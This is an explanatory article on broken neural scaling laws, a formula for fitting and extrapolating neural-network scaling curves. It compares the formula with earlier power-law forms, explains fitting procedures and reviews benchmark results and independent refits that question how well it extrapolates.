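# Broken neural scaling laws: fitting and extrapolating scaling curves with breaks

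## Scaling curves with breaks and the formula that describes them

A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) is a formula for how a neural network's performance changes with more training data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or more compute (the arithmetic done in training). *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced it because the formulas then in use could not fit some of the curves that experiments produce, such as those that reverse direction or drop suddenly after a long flat stretch.

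A scaling curve plots a model's performance against one quantity that is increased, such as the size of the training set. To draw one, researchers train a series of models that differ only in that quantity, test each one, and plot one point per model. Performance is usually measured as some kind of error, so a falling curve means the models are improving.

Many scaling curves follow a power law,

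y = b·x^(−c)

where x is the quantity that grows, y is the error, and b and c are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −c. That is why a power law looks straight when both axes are logarithmic. In practical terms, every tenfold increase in x multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−c). With c = 0.1 the factor is 0.79, so ten times the data removes about a fifth of the error, and ten times more again removes a fifth of what is left.

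Researchers fit scaling curves to extrapolate, that is, to predict performance at scales larger than any used in the fit, and a straight line is easy to extend. They need these predictions because large training runs are too expensive for trial and error. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models improve smoothly and predictably with size, data and compute. They drew working rules from the fits, for example that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues fitted scaling curves for models that help robots plan, so that a laboratory can forecast the return on another tenfold increase in compute before spending the money. Caballero and colleagues also argue for extrapolation because the method that does best in small runs is often not the one that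 does best in large runs, so ranking small models by their current scores can pick the wrong method.

All of this depends on the line staying straight. Upstream performance, measured on the same kind of data as the model trained on, usually follows a power law over a wide range. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, describes the usual curve as a flat stretch at the level of random guessing, then a power law, then a plateau at an error that no amount of scale removes. A plain power law fits the middle but misses both transitions. Downstream performance, measured on separate tasks after training, is even harder to fit. Some curves show double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again, and on tasks such as arithmetic the error can stay high for a long time and then drop sharply.

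### Four earlier formulas

The labels M1 to M4 for the alternatives to BNSL come from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022). In the table, a turning point is where the curve changes between falling and rising. An inflection is where the curve, plotted on linear rather than logarithmic axes, changes between getting steeper and getting shallower, as in the middle of a letter S.

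| Formula | Equation | Constants | Turning point | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, plain power law | y = b·x^(−c) | 2 | no | no |
| M2, with a floor | y = a + b·x^(−c) | 3 | no | no |
| M3, with a delayed start | y = a + b·(x + d)^(−c) | 4 | no | no |
| M4, with an S-shaped start | (y − a)/(y₀ − y)^k = b·x^(−c) | 5 | no | yes |
| BNSL with n breaks | given below | 3n + 3 | yes | yes |

The verdicts on M1, M2 and M3 follow from their first and second derivatives. The slope of M2 is −b·c·x^(−c−1), which is negative for every positive x, so the curve always falls. Its second derivative is b·c·(c+1)·x^(−c−2), which is always positive, so the curve gets steadily shallower. M1 has the same derivatives, and M3 has them with x + d in place of x. M3 looks delayed on logarithmic axes, where it stays flat until x reaches about d, but on ordinary axes its error falls fastest at the start.

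The literature gives two versions of M3. The table uses the equation from the text where Caballero and colleagues introduce M3. Their own table of derivatives, and the paper by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, instead add the constant to 1/x, which produces a curve that starts as a power law and levels off at large x. Neither version has a turning point or an inflection, so the mathematical argument holds for both. But the M3 scores that Caballero and colleagues compare with BNSL came from Alabdulmohsin's group, so they are presumably for the version that levels off.

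M4 was an attempt to deal with the flat start. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show the difficulty on a toy problem in which a simple classifier learns to tell apart the two halves of a 100-dimensional sphere. A random 20% of the training examples have the wrong label, so the best possible error is 20%. With few examples, the classifier does hardly better than guessing. It then improves quickly, and the error in excess of 20% follows a power law only after that. M2 extrapolated well only when they fitted it to points from the power-law stage, while M4 worked with the early points included.

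In M4, y₀ is the error of random guessing, a is the floor, and k controls how far the start of the curve departs from a power law. When k = 0, the equation reduces to M2. M4 can have an inflection point. In an example from Caballero and colleagues, setting k = 1, b = 1, c = 2, y₀ = 3/4 and a = 1/4 gives y = 1/4 + (1/2)/(1 + x²). This curve starts flat at 3/4, is steepest at the inflection point x ≈ 0.58, and then approaches 1/4.

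M4 cannot have a turning point because its equation gives x as a function of y, with exactly one x for each y. A double-descent curve passes through the same error at three different scales, which would require three values of x for one y.

### The BNSL formula

The formula that Caballero and colleagues propose is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

where the sign ∏ means that one bracket for each break, i = 1 to n, multiplies the rest. A break is a place on the curve where one power law gives way to another with a different slope. The constants do the following work:

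- a is the limit that performance approaches as x grows without end.
- b sets the height of the curve, as an intercept does for a straight line.
- c₀ is the steepness of the first segment on logarithmic axes. If the curve begins with a stretch of random guessing, c₀ is zero and b is the random-guessing error minus a.
- dᵢ is the value of x at which break i happens.
- cᵢ is the change in steepness at break i. A positive value makes the curve fall faster afterwards.
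- fᵢ is the width of break i. A small value means a sharp corner and a large value a long bend. (The paper calls this constant the sharpness, which is confusing, since sharper breaks have smaller values.)

With no breaks, the product disappears and BNSL reduces to M2, which has three constants. Each break adds three more, so one break takes six constants and two breaks take nine. Villalobos judged M4 and BNSL the best available options for the transitions at the ends of the curve, but noted that BNSL has significantly more parameters to fit. M4 with k = 1 is exactly a one-break BNSL with c₀ = 0 and c₁·f₁ = 1, as the example above shows.

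To see why the formula gives a chain of nearly straight segments, set a to zero and take logarithms:

log y = log b − c₀·log x − Σ cᵢ·fᵢ·log(1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))

Each term of the sum is close to 0 when x is far below dᵢ, because the fraction raised to 1/fᵢ is then close to 0 and the logarithm is close to log 1 = 0. When x is far above dᵢ, the 1 inside the logarithm is negligible, fᵢ cancels, and the term is approximately cᵢ·log(x/dᵢ), a straight line in log x. Each break therefore changes the slope to the right of dᵢ and barely affects the curve to the left. If a is not zero, the segments are straight for y − a, but y itself flattens as it approaches the floor a.

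After k breaks, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k), so the error falls while that sum is positive and rises while it is negative. For example, if c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = −0.5 and c₂ = 0.6, the running sums are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, and the error falls, rises and falls again. This pattern is double descent, and the formula describes it with two breaks and nine constants.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, suggests that the change of slope at a turning point determines how wide the break is. The paper extends BNSL to several quantities varying at once (the unified neural scaling law, or UNSL) and reports that wherever a curve changes direction, it always seems to behave like a sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising. In BNSL, such a sum is a break with f = 1/|c|. A turn from slope −0.3 to +0.2 would then have f = 2,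 a very gradual bend. The 2022 formula allows any width there, so it has one more constant than the turn seems to need. The 2026 paper also points out that the logarithmic form has the structure of a neural network with one hidden layer of n units, which is why BNSL with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve.

### A worked curve

Take one break with a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.4, d₁ = 10,000 and f₁ = 0.25, and let x be the number of training examples. The curve starts with slope −0.1 and ends with slope −0.5.

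| x | BNSL | First power law alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.040 | 0.25 |

At 100 examples, the bracket in the formula is 1 + (0.01)⁴, which is almost exactly 1, so y is 100^(−0.1) = 0.63. At the break, the bracket equals 2, and multiplying by 2^(−0.1) = 0.93 lowers y from 0.40 to 0.37. At a million examples, the bracket is about 10⁸. Raising it to the power −0.1 gives 0.16, and multiplying that by 1,000,000^(−0.1) = 0.25 gives 0.040.

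A power law fitted to the first two rows and extended to a million examples would predict an error six times too high. It would also overestimate the data needed to reach an error of 0.040 by a factor of a hundred million, predicting 10¹⁴ examples when the broken curve reaches that error at a million.

The width f can be read in powers of ten. The same constant appears as Δ in *SmoothlyBrokenPowerLaw1D*, the version of the formula in Astropy, a widely used Python library for astronomers. According to Astropy's documentation, the slope changes within about Δ powers of ten on either side of the break. With f = 0.25, that range runs from roughly 5,600 to 17,800 examples and contains about four fifths of the change in slope. With f = 1, the range would run from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The error would drop to 0.30 at the break and from 0.50 to 0.48 at 1,000 examples, but it would hardly change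 at a million.

### Fitting the constants

The constants have to be estimated from measured points. Caballero and colleagues do this in two steps, using standard routines from the Python library SciPy. A grid search first tries many combinations of values and keeps the best. Nonlinear least squares then starts from that combination and adjusts all the constants together until the fit stops improving. The grid search matters because, with several breaks to place, least squares can get stuck on a poor fit if it starts from poor values.

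Both steps minimise the squared difference between the logarithms of measured and fitted values. Working in logarithms makes the error relative. As Alabdulmohsin and colleagues explain, predicting 1.0 when the truth is 0.99 counts the same as predicting 0.1 when the truth is 0.099, because each is off by about 1%. For numerical stability, the 2022 procedure adds 1 to every value before taking the logarithm, which undoes much of this benefit for values well below 1. A fit that gives 0.05 where the measurement is 0.04 is off by 25%, and so is one that gives 0.50 for 0.40, but with the added 1 the first miss counts about fifty times less than the second. The 2022 paper scores its predictions without the added 1, so the fit minimises a slightly different quantity from the one reported. The 2026 paper adds 10^(−16) instead, which has no such effect.

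A curve that fits the data closely can still predict poorly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted M2 to its error on a downstream recognition task. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the points almost equally well. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but the curve that best predicted the error between one and two billion examples had an exponent of 0.40. With an exponent of 0.24, ten times the data reduces the error above the floor to 58% of its previous value, and with 0.40 it reduces it to 40%. M2 has only three constants, and a formula with six or nine has more ways to fit the same points and give different predictions beyond them.

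To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the last few points at the large end of the fitted range as a validation set, fitting BNSL with different numbers of breaks to the smaller points, and choosing the number that best predicts the validation set. The held-out points lie at still larger scales and are used only to check the final prediction. Caballero and colleagues do not rely on visual inspection to count breaks, because a small change of slope can be hard to see on a plot.

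"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" also allows for cropping, which means discarding early points. If a curve has a sharp break early on and a gentle one later, the points before the sharp break may contribute nothing to a forecast, and it can be better to drop them and fit one break instead of two. The paper uses the validation points to choose where to crop, just as it uses them to choose the number of breaks. Cropping is not always right, though. In some of the paper's examples, only one fitted point lies beyond the last break. One point cannot determine a slope, so the forecast must also use the points from before the break.

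By 2026 the fitting procedure had become more elaborate. Caballero and colleagues fit UNSL with an optimiser designed for training neural networks, running 20,000 steps from each of 20 random starting points and keeping the run with the lowest error on the training points. They also penalise large exponents, which makes the curve less likely to fit noise with sharp changes of slope, and they use the validation points to choose the strength of that penalty. They then add the validation points back to the fitting data, so that the final curve uses the largest models available.

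### Where the formula came from

Astrophysicists used smoothly broken power laws long before anyone applied them to neural networks, and Caballero and colleagues say they got the idea from that work. One paper they cite, *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum* (Ambrosi, An and colleagues, 2017), reports the DAMPE satellite's measurements of high-energy electrons and positrons from space. The number of particles falls with energy as a power law with exponent 3.1 up to about 0.9 teraelectronvolts, and with exponent 3.9 beyond. The team fixed the width of the break at 0.1 in advance and found that the broken law fit better than a single power law, with a significance of 6.6 standard deviations. The satellite had measured particles on both sides of the break, so the formula only had to fit existing data. Forecasting a neural network's performance is harder because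 the formula must also predict values beyond the measured range.

The form had also appeared once in machine learning. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) studied language models trained first on ordinary text and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on a fixed amount of Python code. Models trained on the code alone eventually ran out of data and stopped improving as they grew. For models that had seen text first, the slope only became shallower, which amounts to a break. In their discussion, they combined their own result with the earlier law of Kaplan's group to get an equation for the loss. With the amount of code fixed, this equation adds two power laws of model size and raises the sum to a further power. It is a smoothly broken power law with one break and five constants, and adding a floor makes it match a one-break BNSL. According to Caballero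 and colleagues, Hernandez's group mentioned the equation only in passing, never fitted it to data, and did not consider curves with more than one break.

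## The authors' own tests of extrapolation

For their main test, Caballero and colleagues used a benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released with M4. It contains 72 scaling curves for image classification and 20 for language, all plotted against the amount of training data. The benchmark requires fitting each formula to the points up to half the largest data size and scoring its predictions for the points beyond. BNSL had the lowest error on 50 of the 72 image curves (69.44%), and the next best formula on 10 (13.89%). On the language curves, BNSL had the lowest error on 15 of the 20 (75%), and the next best formula on 2 (10%).

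The error here is the root mean squared log error,

RMSLE = √( Σ (log yᵢ − log ŷᵢ)² / N )

where yᵢ is the measured value at a held-out point, ŷᵢ is the predicted value, and N is the number of held-out points. Suppose a curve has two held-out points, with measured errors of 0.20 and 0.10, and a formula predicts 0.22 and 0.10. The logarithms differ by 0.095 at one point and by 0 at the other. The squares average 0.0045, and the square root of that is 0.067. Small values can be read as percentages, so this formula typically misses by about 7%.

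### Results on the benchmark

BNSL's success varied a good deal between the parts of the benchmark:

| Curves | Number | BNSL had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Birds 200 (images) | 18 | 16 |
| ImageNet (images) | 18 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 18 | 11 |
| Caltech101 (images) | 18 | 8 |
| BIG-Bench (language tasks) | 10 | 7 |
| Language modelling | 5 | 3 |
| Translation | 5 | 5 |

To produce the image curves, Alabdulmohsin's group trained six networks on increasing amounts of data from a private collection of 300 million images. They then gave each network 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples of every class in a new dataset and measured its error rate. A "10-shot" curve uses 10 examples per class. Six networks, four datasets and three numbers of examples make 72 curves, but the curves are not fully independent. The twelve curves for each network come from the same series of training runs,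 so an irregularity in that series can affect all twelve comparisons.

One of BNSL's largest wins and one of its clearest losses look like this in RMSLE:

| Curve | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 10-shot, BiT/101/3 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.0067 |
| Caltech101 10-shot, MiX/L/16 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.213 |

BiT/101/3 is a residual network, a standard design for image recognition, with 494 million parameters. BNSL's predictions for it were typically off by less than 1%, M4's by about 3%, and the plain power law's by about 13%. For MiX/L/16, an MLP-mixer with 226 million parameters, BNSL's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.13 for the plain power law.

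Caballero and colleagues concluded from plots of the poor Caltech101 forecasts that the largest fitted point probably lay near or before a break. They add that there were too few points for the fitting routine to tell a real break from noise. However, the plain power law, which has two constants, was fitted to the same points and predicted better than BNSL on five of the six mixer curves for Caltech101. A hidden break makes forecasting harder for every formula, so it cannot be the whole reason BNSL did worse. The explanation is also of limited use to a forecaster, who has no later points to show that a break is close.

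### What a share of wins measures

A formula's share of wins depends on which other formulas it is compared with. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared M1 through M4, M4 came first on more than 70% of the image curves. When BNSL was added to the comparison, no other formula came first on more than 14%, even though M4's predictions had not become any worse.

The share of wins also gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one. On the 18 ImageNet curves, BNSL's average RMSLE is much lower than M4's, at 0.006 compared with 0.016. On the 18 Caltech101 curves, it is slightly lower, at 0.077 compared with 0.089, even though BNSL wins fewer than half of them. The first version of the BNSL paper, from October 2022, reported that BNSL's average RMSLE across the whole set was 0.86 times that of the previous best method, which is a useful gain but a more modest one than the share of wins suggests.

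Some of BNSL's wins are too narrow to mean much. Each translation curve has only one held-out point, at 512 million sentence pairs. For the translation model with 28 encoder and 6 decoder layers, BNSL's error was 0.0169 and M4's was 0.0181. Caballero and colleagues got the M4 figure through correspondence with Alabdulmohsin's group, but that group's own paper gives 0.013, which would make M4 the winner. The published M4 errors are also lower than BNSL's on two BIG-Bench curves counted as BNSL wins, 0.0092 against 0.0095 for one and 0.0029 against 0.0070 for the other. With the published figures, BNSL would win 12 of the 20 language curves instead of 15.

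BNSL's own scores also changed between versions of the paper, although the formula stayed the same. The October 2022 version reported wins on 63.89% of the image curves and 55% of the language curves, and a later version reported 69.44% and 75%. On the 25-shot CIFAR-100 curve for one vision transformer, BNSL's error fell from 0.032 to 0.021, just enough to beat M2's unchanged 0.022. On a 5-shot CIFAR-100 curve for BiT/101/3, its error rose from 0.024 to 0.038, which turned a win into a loss. Refitting BNSL can therefore make it win or lose a curve. Caballero and colleagues also had the held-out points available throughout, unlike someone forecasting before the large model exists.

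The benchmark's main limitation is its short range. Most uses of scaling curves involve predicting much more than a doubling of data, and the prediction error from a wrong slope grows with distance. If a fitted exponent is wrong by 0.1, a twofold extrapolation is off by about 7%, but a thousandfold extrapolation is off by a factor of two. Caballero and colleagues show some extrapolations of more than tenfold for mixers on ImageNet, but they don't compare them with predictions from the other formulas.

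### Demonstrations on other kinds of curve

The rest of the paper applies BNSL to a wide range of published results. The plots cover image and video generation, speech recognition, robot control, forces within molecules and the accuracy of models after compression. The quantity on the horizontal axis also varies. In one plot it is the size of a database a language model can search, and in another it is the amount of computation a program uses to choose its moves in the board game Hex.

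Of the demonstrations, double descent most clearly needs the new formula. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues had trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to translate text, and found double descent in the test error as the models became wider. Caballero and colleagues fitted a BNSL with two breaks to this curve and predicted the held-out points beyond the fitted range. M1 to M4 cannot fit such a curve because they have no turning points. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) later examined whether BNSL forecasts such curves better than other flexible methods.

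In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Caballero and colleagues extrapolated the Connect Four results of AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, separately for compute, number of training positions and number of parameters. They also extrapolated the scores of two other algorithms on the video games StarPilot and Heist. Another plot covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards answers that people prefer. It shows Elo scores, which are ratings computed from crowdworkers' choices between answers, against model size.

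Caballero and colleagues took published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They fitted BNSL to the seven smaller models and predicted the scores of the largest, which had more than ten times as many parameters as the next one down. The predictions were accurate for the plotted tasks. But the researchers present these tasks as examples where seven data points are enough, and say that on many others the results vary so much between training runs that an accurate forecast would need considerably more. The plots show that such forecasts can succeed, but not how often they would on tasks chosen in advance.

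Almost none of these demonstrations compare BNSL with another formula. One exception uses vision transformers trained with the best split of compute between model size and data. On 10-shot ImageNet classification, BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.0088 and M3 had 0.0147. When the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet instead, BNSL had 0.0054 and M3 had 0.0057, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.0035 that the paper gives for each score.

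The missing comparisons matter because BNSL without a break is M2, so BNSL can describe any curve that M2 describes. A good BNSL forecast therefore shows that the formula is flexible enough for the curve, but only a comparison with M2 can show that the break improved the forecast.

### The 100,000-fold extrapolation to GPT-4

The paper's longest extrapolation is to GPT-4. Caballero and colleagues took their data from a figure in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The figure plots how well models of different sizes predict the next word in OpenAI's internal code, which was not part of their training data. They fitted BNSL to models trained with less than 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's result, the only held-out point.

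OpenAI had already predicted that point with a simpler formula, a power law with a floor (M2), fitted to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Its researchers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run, and it was highly accurate. The BNSL forecast came after the result was public.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also found no need for a break when it fitted the curve from OpenAI's figure, which includes GPT-4 and spans about ten powers of ten in compute. A plain power law accounted for 96% of the variation between the points (R² = 0.96). Adding a floor of about 0.92 bits per word raised the R² to 0.9999, which leaves almost no variation for a break to explain.

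The BNSL fit extrapolated across a gap at least ten times wider than OpenAI's. This would count in BNSL's favour only if BNSL beat an M2 fit to the same small models, and Caballero and colleagues do not report such a fit. The result shows that the additional constants did no harm on a very smooth curve. Because this curve has no visible change of slope, the result is not evidence that BNSL can predict one 100,000-fold away.

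The same OpenAI report describes a task where a break would matter. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and M2 cannot fit such a reversal.

### Fitted points and constants

A one-break BNSL has six constants. Seven fitted points, as in the GPT-3 examples, are only one more than the number of constants, so the fit can average out little of the noise. The plot for context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, has even fewer points. It shows a language model's score on questions about stories at four lengths, from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws (BNSL)* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), the slides for the paper's conference presentation, every plot has at least one held-out point,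 so at most three points were left for fitting.

Three points cannot determine six constants. A curve could pass exactly through all three and then continue straight, flatten out or turn upwards, depending on where the fit places the break. An accurate prediction of the fourth point must therefore depend partly on something other than the data, such as the starting values or a limit on the constants.

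Fixing some constants in advance would reduce the problem, but the paper's description of the fitting procedure does not mention this. The programs in *Code Release for "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (BNSL) paper* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) leave all six constants free and use a SciPy routine that, with its default settings, does not run when there are fewer points than constants. Caballero and colleagues must therefore have fitted the context-length curve in some other way, perhaps by fixing constants or leaving out the break. They do not describe the method in the paper, and the release does not include that fit. Its only measured curve is for four-digit addition, and it contains none of the benchmark fits. Caballero and colleagues also warn users of the release that they may need to adjust the range and resolution of the grid search to fit their own data well.

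Most plots in the paper also show only the region around one break, so apart from double descent and a curve of error against training steps, they mainly test the formula's simplest broken form. Many of the data points come from figures in other groups' papers. Reading values off a figure can add small errors, and with so few points these can noticeably move a fitted break. The benchmark is stronger evidence than these plots because it applies one scoring rule to five formulas and includes the curves on which BNSL fails.

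## Independent tests and the charge of overfitting

The usual objection to a formula with this many constants is that it can fit anything, so a good fit proves very little. BNSL is this flexible. Caballero and colleagues prove in an appendix to the 2026 paper on UNSL that, with enough breaks, the formula can come arbitrarily close to any continuous curve of positive values over a bounded range.

The proof rests on the neural-network structure of the formula's logarithmic form. With a = 0 and softplus(z) standing for log(1 + e^z), that form is

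log y = log b − c₀·log x − Σ cᵢ·fᵢ·softplus((log x − log dᵢ)/fᵢ)

Each term of the sum works like one hidden unit of a network. It shifts and rescales the input log x, bends the result with softplus, and multiplies it by a weight. The term c₀·log x connects the input directly to the output. Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function of one or more inputs on a bounded region, provided its bending function is continuous and not a polynomial. Softplus meets both conditions, so the result also applies to BNSL, with one break per hidden unit.

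The theorem does not give the number of breaks a curve needs, and a BNSL with only one break is far from universal because it cannot fit double descent. The theorem also applies only inside the fitted range. Beyond its last break, every BNSL is a power law with a floor, so extra breaks affect a long forecast mainly through the slope of the last segment.

Overfitting harms extrapolation by distorting that slope. Suppose the true curve is a plain power law and the largest fitted model happens to score 2% too low. A fit with a sharp break one doubling earlier will match this low score by making the slope 0.03 steeper. For a model a hundred times larger, its prediction will then be about 14% too low. The same low score would hardly change a plain power law fitted to all the points.

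Caballero and colleagues acknowledged this flexibility in 2022. They replied that real scaling curves usually need few breaks, and that the formula should be judged by how well it extrapolates. That is a fair standard, and other researchers have since applied it, although most were promoting a rival method.

### The benchmark refitted

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Dongwoo Lee and colleagues refitted all five formulas to the same 72 image curves as the BNSL paper. The table compares their average RMSLE for BNSL with the average of the per-curve scores in the BNSL paper.

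| Image dataset (18 curves each) | M4 | BNSL, original fits | BNSL, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0158 | 0.0059 | 0.0121 |
| Birds 200 | 0.0302 | 0.0158 | 0.0242 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0315 | 0.0278 | 0.0351 |
| Caltech101 | 0.0886 | 0.0769 | 0.0911 |
| All 72 curves | 0.0415 | 0.0316 | 0.0406 |

M4's average errors are almost identical in the two papers, which indicates that both used the same curves and scoring. BNSL's average errors are higher in the refit on all four datasets, and double on ImageNet. The difference must therefore come from how each group fitted BNSL. BNSL's average error is about a quarter below M4's in the original fits but almost equal to it in the refit.

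Lee and colleagues got their code from the BNSL group. The code implements the formula as a softplus network, but it included no procedure for choosing the number of breaks or cropping early points. They asked for clarification, received no reply, and built their own procedure from the description in the BNSL paper. They tried four versions, choosing the number of breaks using either the last 10% of the fitted points or only the final point, with or without cropping.

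| Points used for validation | Cropping | Images | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% | no | 0.0406 | 0.0468 |
| Final point | no | 0.0432 | 0.0379 |
| Last 10% | yes | 0.0576 | 0.0477 |
| Final point | yes | 0.0571 | 0.0987 |

On the image curves, cropping raised the error by about 40% or 30%, depending on the validation points. On double descent, it more than doubled the error when a single point determined where to crop. These results support a narrower version of the overfitting charge. The formula can do well, but its forecasts depend heavily on choices that the fitted data barely determine and that a forecaster has to make before seeing the outcome.

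The refit is one reason BNSL can win most curves but have an unremarkable average. Another is that the largest misses dominate an average but hardly affect the share of wins. In the original fits, five of the 72 curves, all for MLP-mixers on Caltech101, account for about 40% of BNSL's total error. On the worst of them, BNSL's error exceeds M4's by 0.083, which cancels its average advantage on eight ImageNet curves. Someone forecasting a single expensive model may care more about avoiding such a miss than about being slightly closer most of the time.

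### Training curves and double descent

Lee and colleagues also tested the formulas on data outside the BNSL benchmark. The language column below combines the benchmark's 20 language curves with 24 curves from small GPT models of increasing width. The double-descent curves come from Nakkiran's group. The last column covers 192 curves that plot loss or a related measure against the number of training tokens a language model has seen.

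| Method | Images (72) | Language (44) | Double descent (16) | Training curves (192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.1046 | 0.0593 | 0.1140 | 0.0732 |
| M2 | 0.0823 | 0.0367 | 0.1140 | 0.0545 |
| M3 | 0.0615 | 0.0367 | 0.1333 | 0.0837 |
| M4 | 0.0415 | 0.0249 | 0.0910 | 0.0410 |
| BNSL | 0.0406 | 0.0223 | 0.0468 | 0.0998 |
| Lee's Bayesian method | 0.0280 | 0.0194 | 0.0335 | 0.0271 |

On double descent, BNSL's error is about half that of M4, the next best formula. The BNSL paper lacked this comparison, which shows that a formula's ability to change direction improves its forecasts on curves that do so.

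On the training curves, BNSL is the worst of the five formulas, with more than twice M4's error. Lee's group does not explain why. Noise may be partly responsible, since each of these curves follows an individual language model, whereas the BNSL paper's own curve over training steps averages more than 600 runs per point. The fitting procedure may also contribute. The group did not try alternative versions of it on these curves because the dataset was too large. When the group fit the same formula with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples many plausible sets of constants and averages their predictions, the error fell from 0.0998 to 0.0690. So part of the problem was using a single set of constants. On the image curves, however, the same technique made BNSL worse.

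The Bayesian method in the last row replaces curve fitting with a trained network. Lee's group wrote rules for generating artificial scaling curves and used them to produce 1.6 million. Some had no breaks, some had one to three breaks and fell throughout, and some fell, rose and fell again. The group hid the right-hand part of each curve and trained a transformer to predict it. Given the first points of a real curve, the network returns a range of likely values for later points in a single pass. Users don't have to choose the number of breaks, because the network has learned which continuations usually follow which beginnings.

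The method handles rising curves differently from BNSL. If the last fitted segment rises, BNSL has no later break to reverse it, so the forecast rises forever. Lee's group considers this unrealistic because such curves usually come down again with enough scale, and every artificial curve with a rising segment does so. The assumption that curves come down again helps on double descent, where it is true by definition. On a task where larger models keep getting worse, the method would wrongly predict a recovery.

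Another experiment in the same paper supports BNSL's central idea. Lee's group trained versions of the network on different kinds of artificial curve. Adding breaks to these curves reduced the error from 0.038 to 0.032 on images, from 0.071 to 0.051 on double descent and from 0.032 to 0.027 on training curves, but made no difference on language. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, the gains come from allowing for breaks. The network with breaks did well on the training curves, so BNSL's weakness there seems to come from how it estimates breaks from a few noisy points.

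There is also reason for some caution about the Bayesian scores. Lee's group adjusted the rules for artificial curves by eye until the curves resembled real ones from various domains, so the method indirectly used some information about the kind of curves it would be tested on. The method's language average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by dataset, which gives an average of about 0.022, almost the same as BNSL's.

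### Forecasting scores on tasks

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used BNSL to predict a language model's accuracy on a task from its average loss on ordinary text. The usual formula for this is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with four constants that runs from chance accuracy to a plateau. They fitted both formulas to models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and tested them on new training runs.

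BNSL's extra flexibility made almost no difference on average. In the paper's results for ten standard benchmarks, BNSL missed by an average of 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curve. BNSL was closer on four benchmarks and the logistic curve on six. BNSL's best result was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it beat every other method in the comparison. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it missed by 6.5 points and the logistic curve by 5.0.

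For model families that were not in the fit, both formulas had about four times the error they had on new runs of familiar models. Hu and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure of formula-based scaling laws and propose a neural network that does better. But the comparison was uneven, because their network used the accuracies from the first fifth of each test run, while the two formulas kept constants fitted to other models. The formulas did receive the true future loss, but that helps little if the relation between loss and accuracy is different in a new family. The result is a good reason not to carry fitted constants from one family to another, but it does not show how BNSL would do if refitted to the new family's early results.

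### Several quantities at once

A laboratory training a model chooses its size, the amount of data and how often to repeat that data, but BNSL has only one input variable. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, showed how much this restriction can worsen extrapolation. They fitted several formulas to nine sets of training runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data, which gave 18 comparisons. They gave BNSL two breaks and a single input.

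BNSL's error, rounded to three decimals, was higher than M4's in twelve of the comparisons, equal in four and lower in two. On the runs from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language models, BNSL and M4 both had an error of 0.067 when predicting the runs with the most compute. The Chinchilla formula, which adds one power law in model size to another in data, had an error of 0.023, and the formula that Bryant and Liu propose had an error of 0.008. More breaks could not have closed this gap, because BNSL makes the same prediction for two runs with the same value of x, even when their models differ in size and their results differ.

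The BNSL group developed UNSL to address this restriction. It extends each power law to several inputs by multiplying powers of them together, and a break becomes a boundary. For instance, with N parameters and D training examples, the boundary may lie where N^p·D^q equals a constant. If p and q are both positive, a larger model reaches the break with less data.

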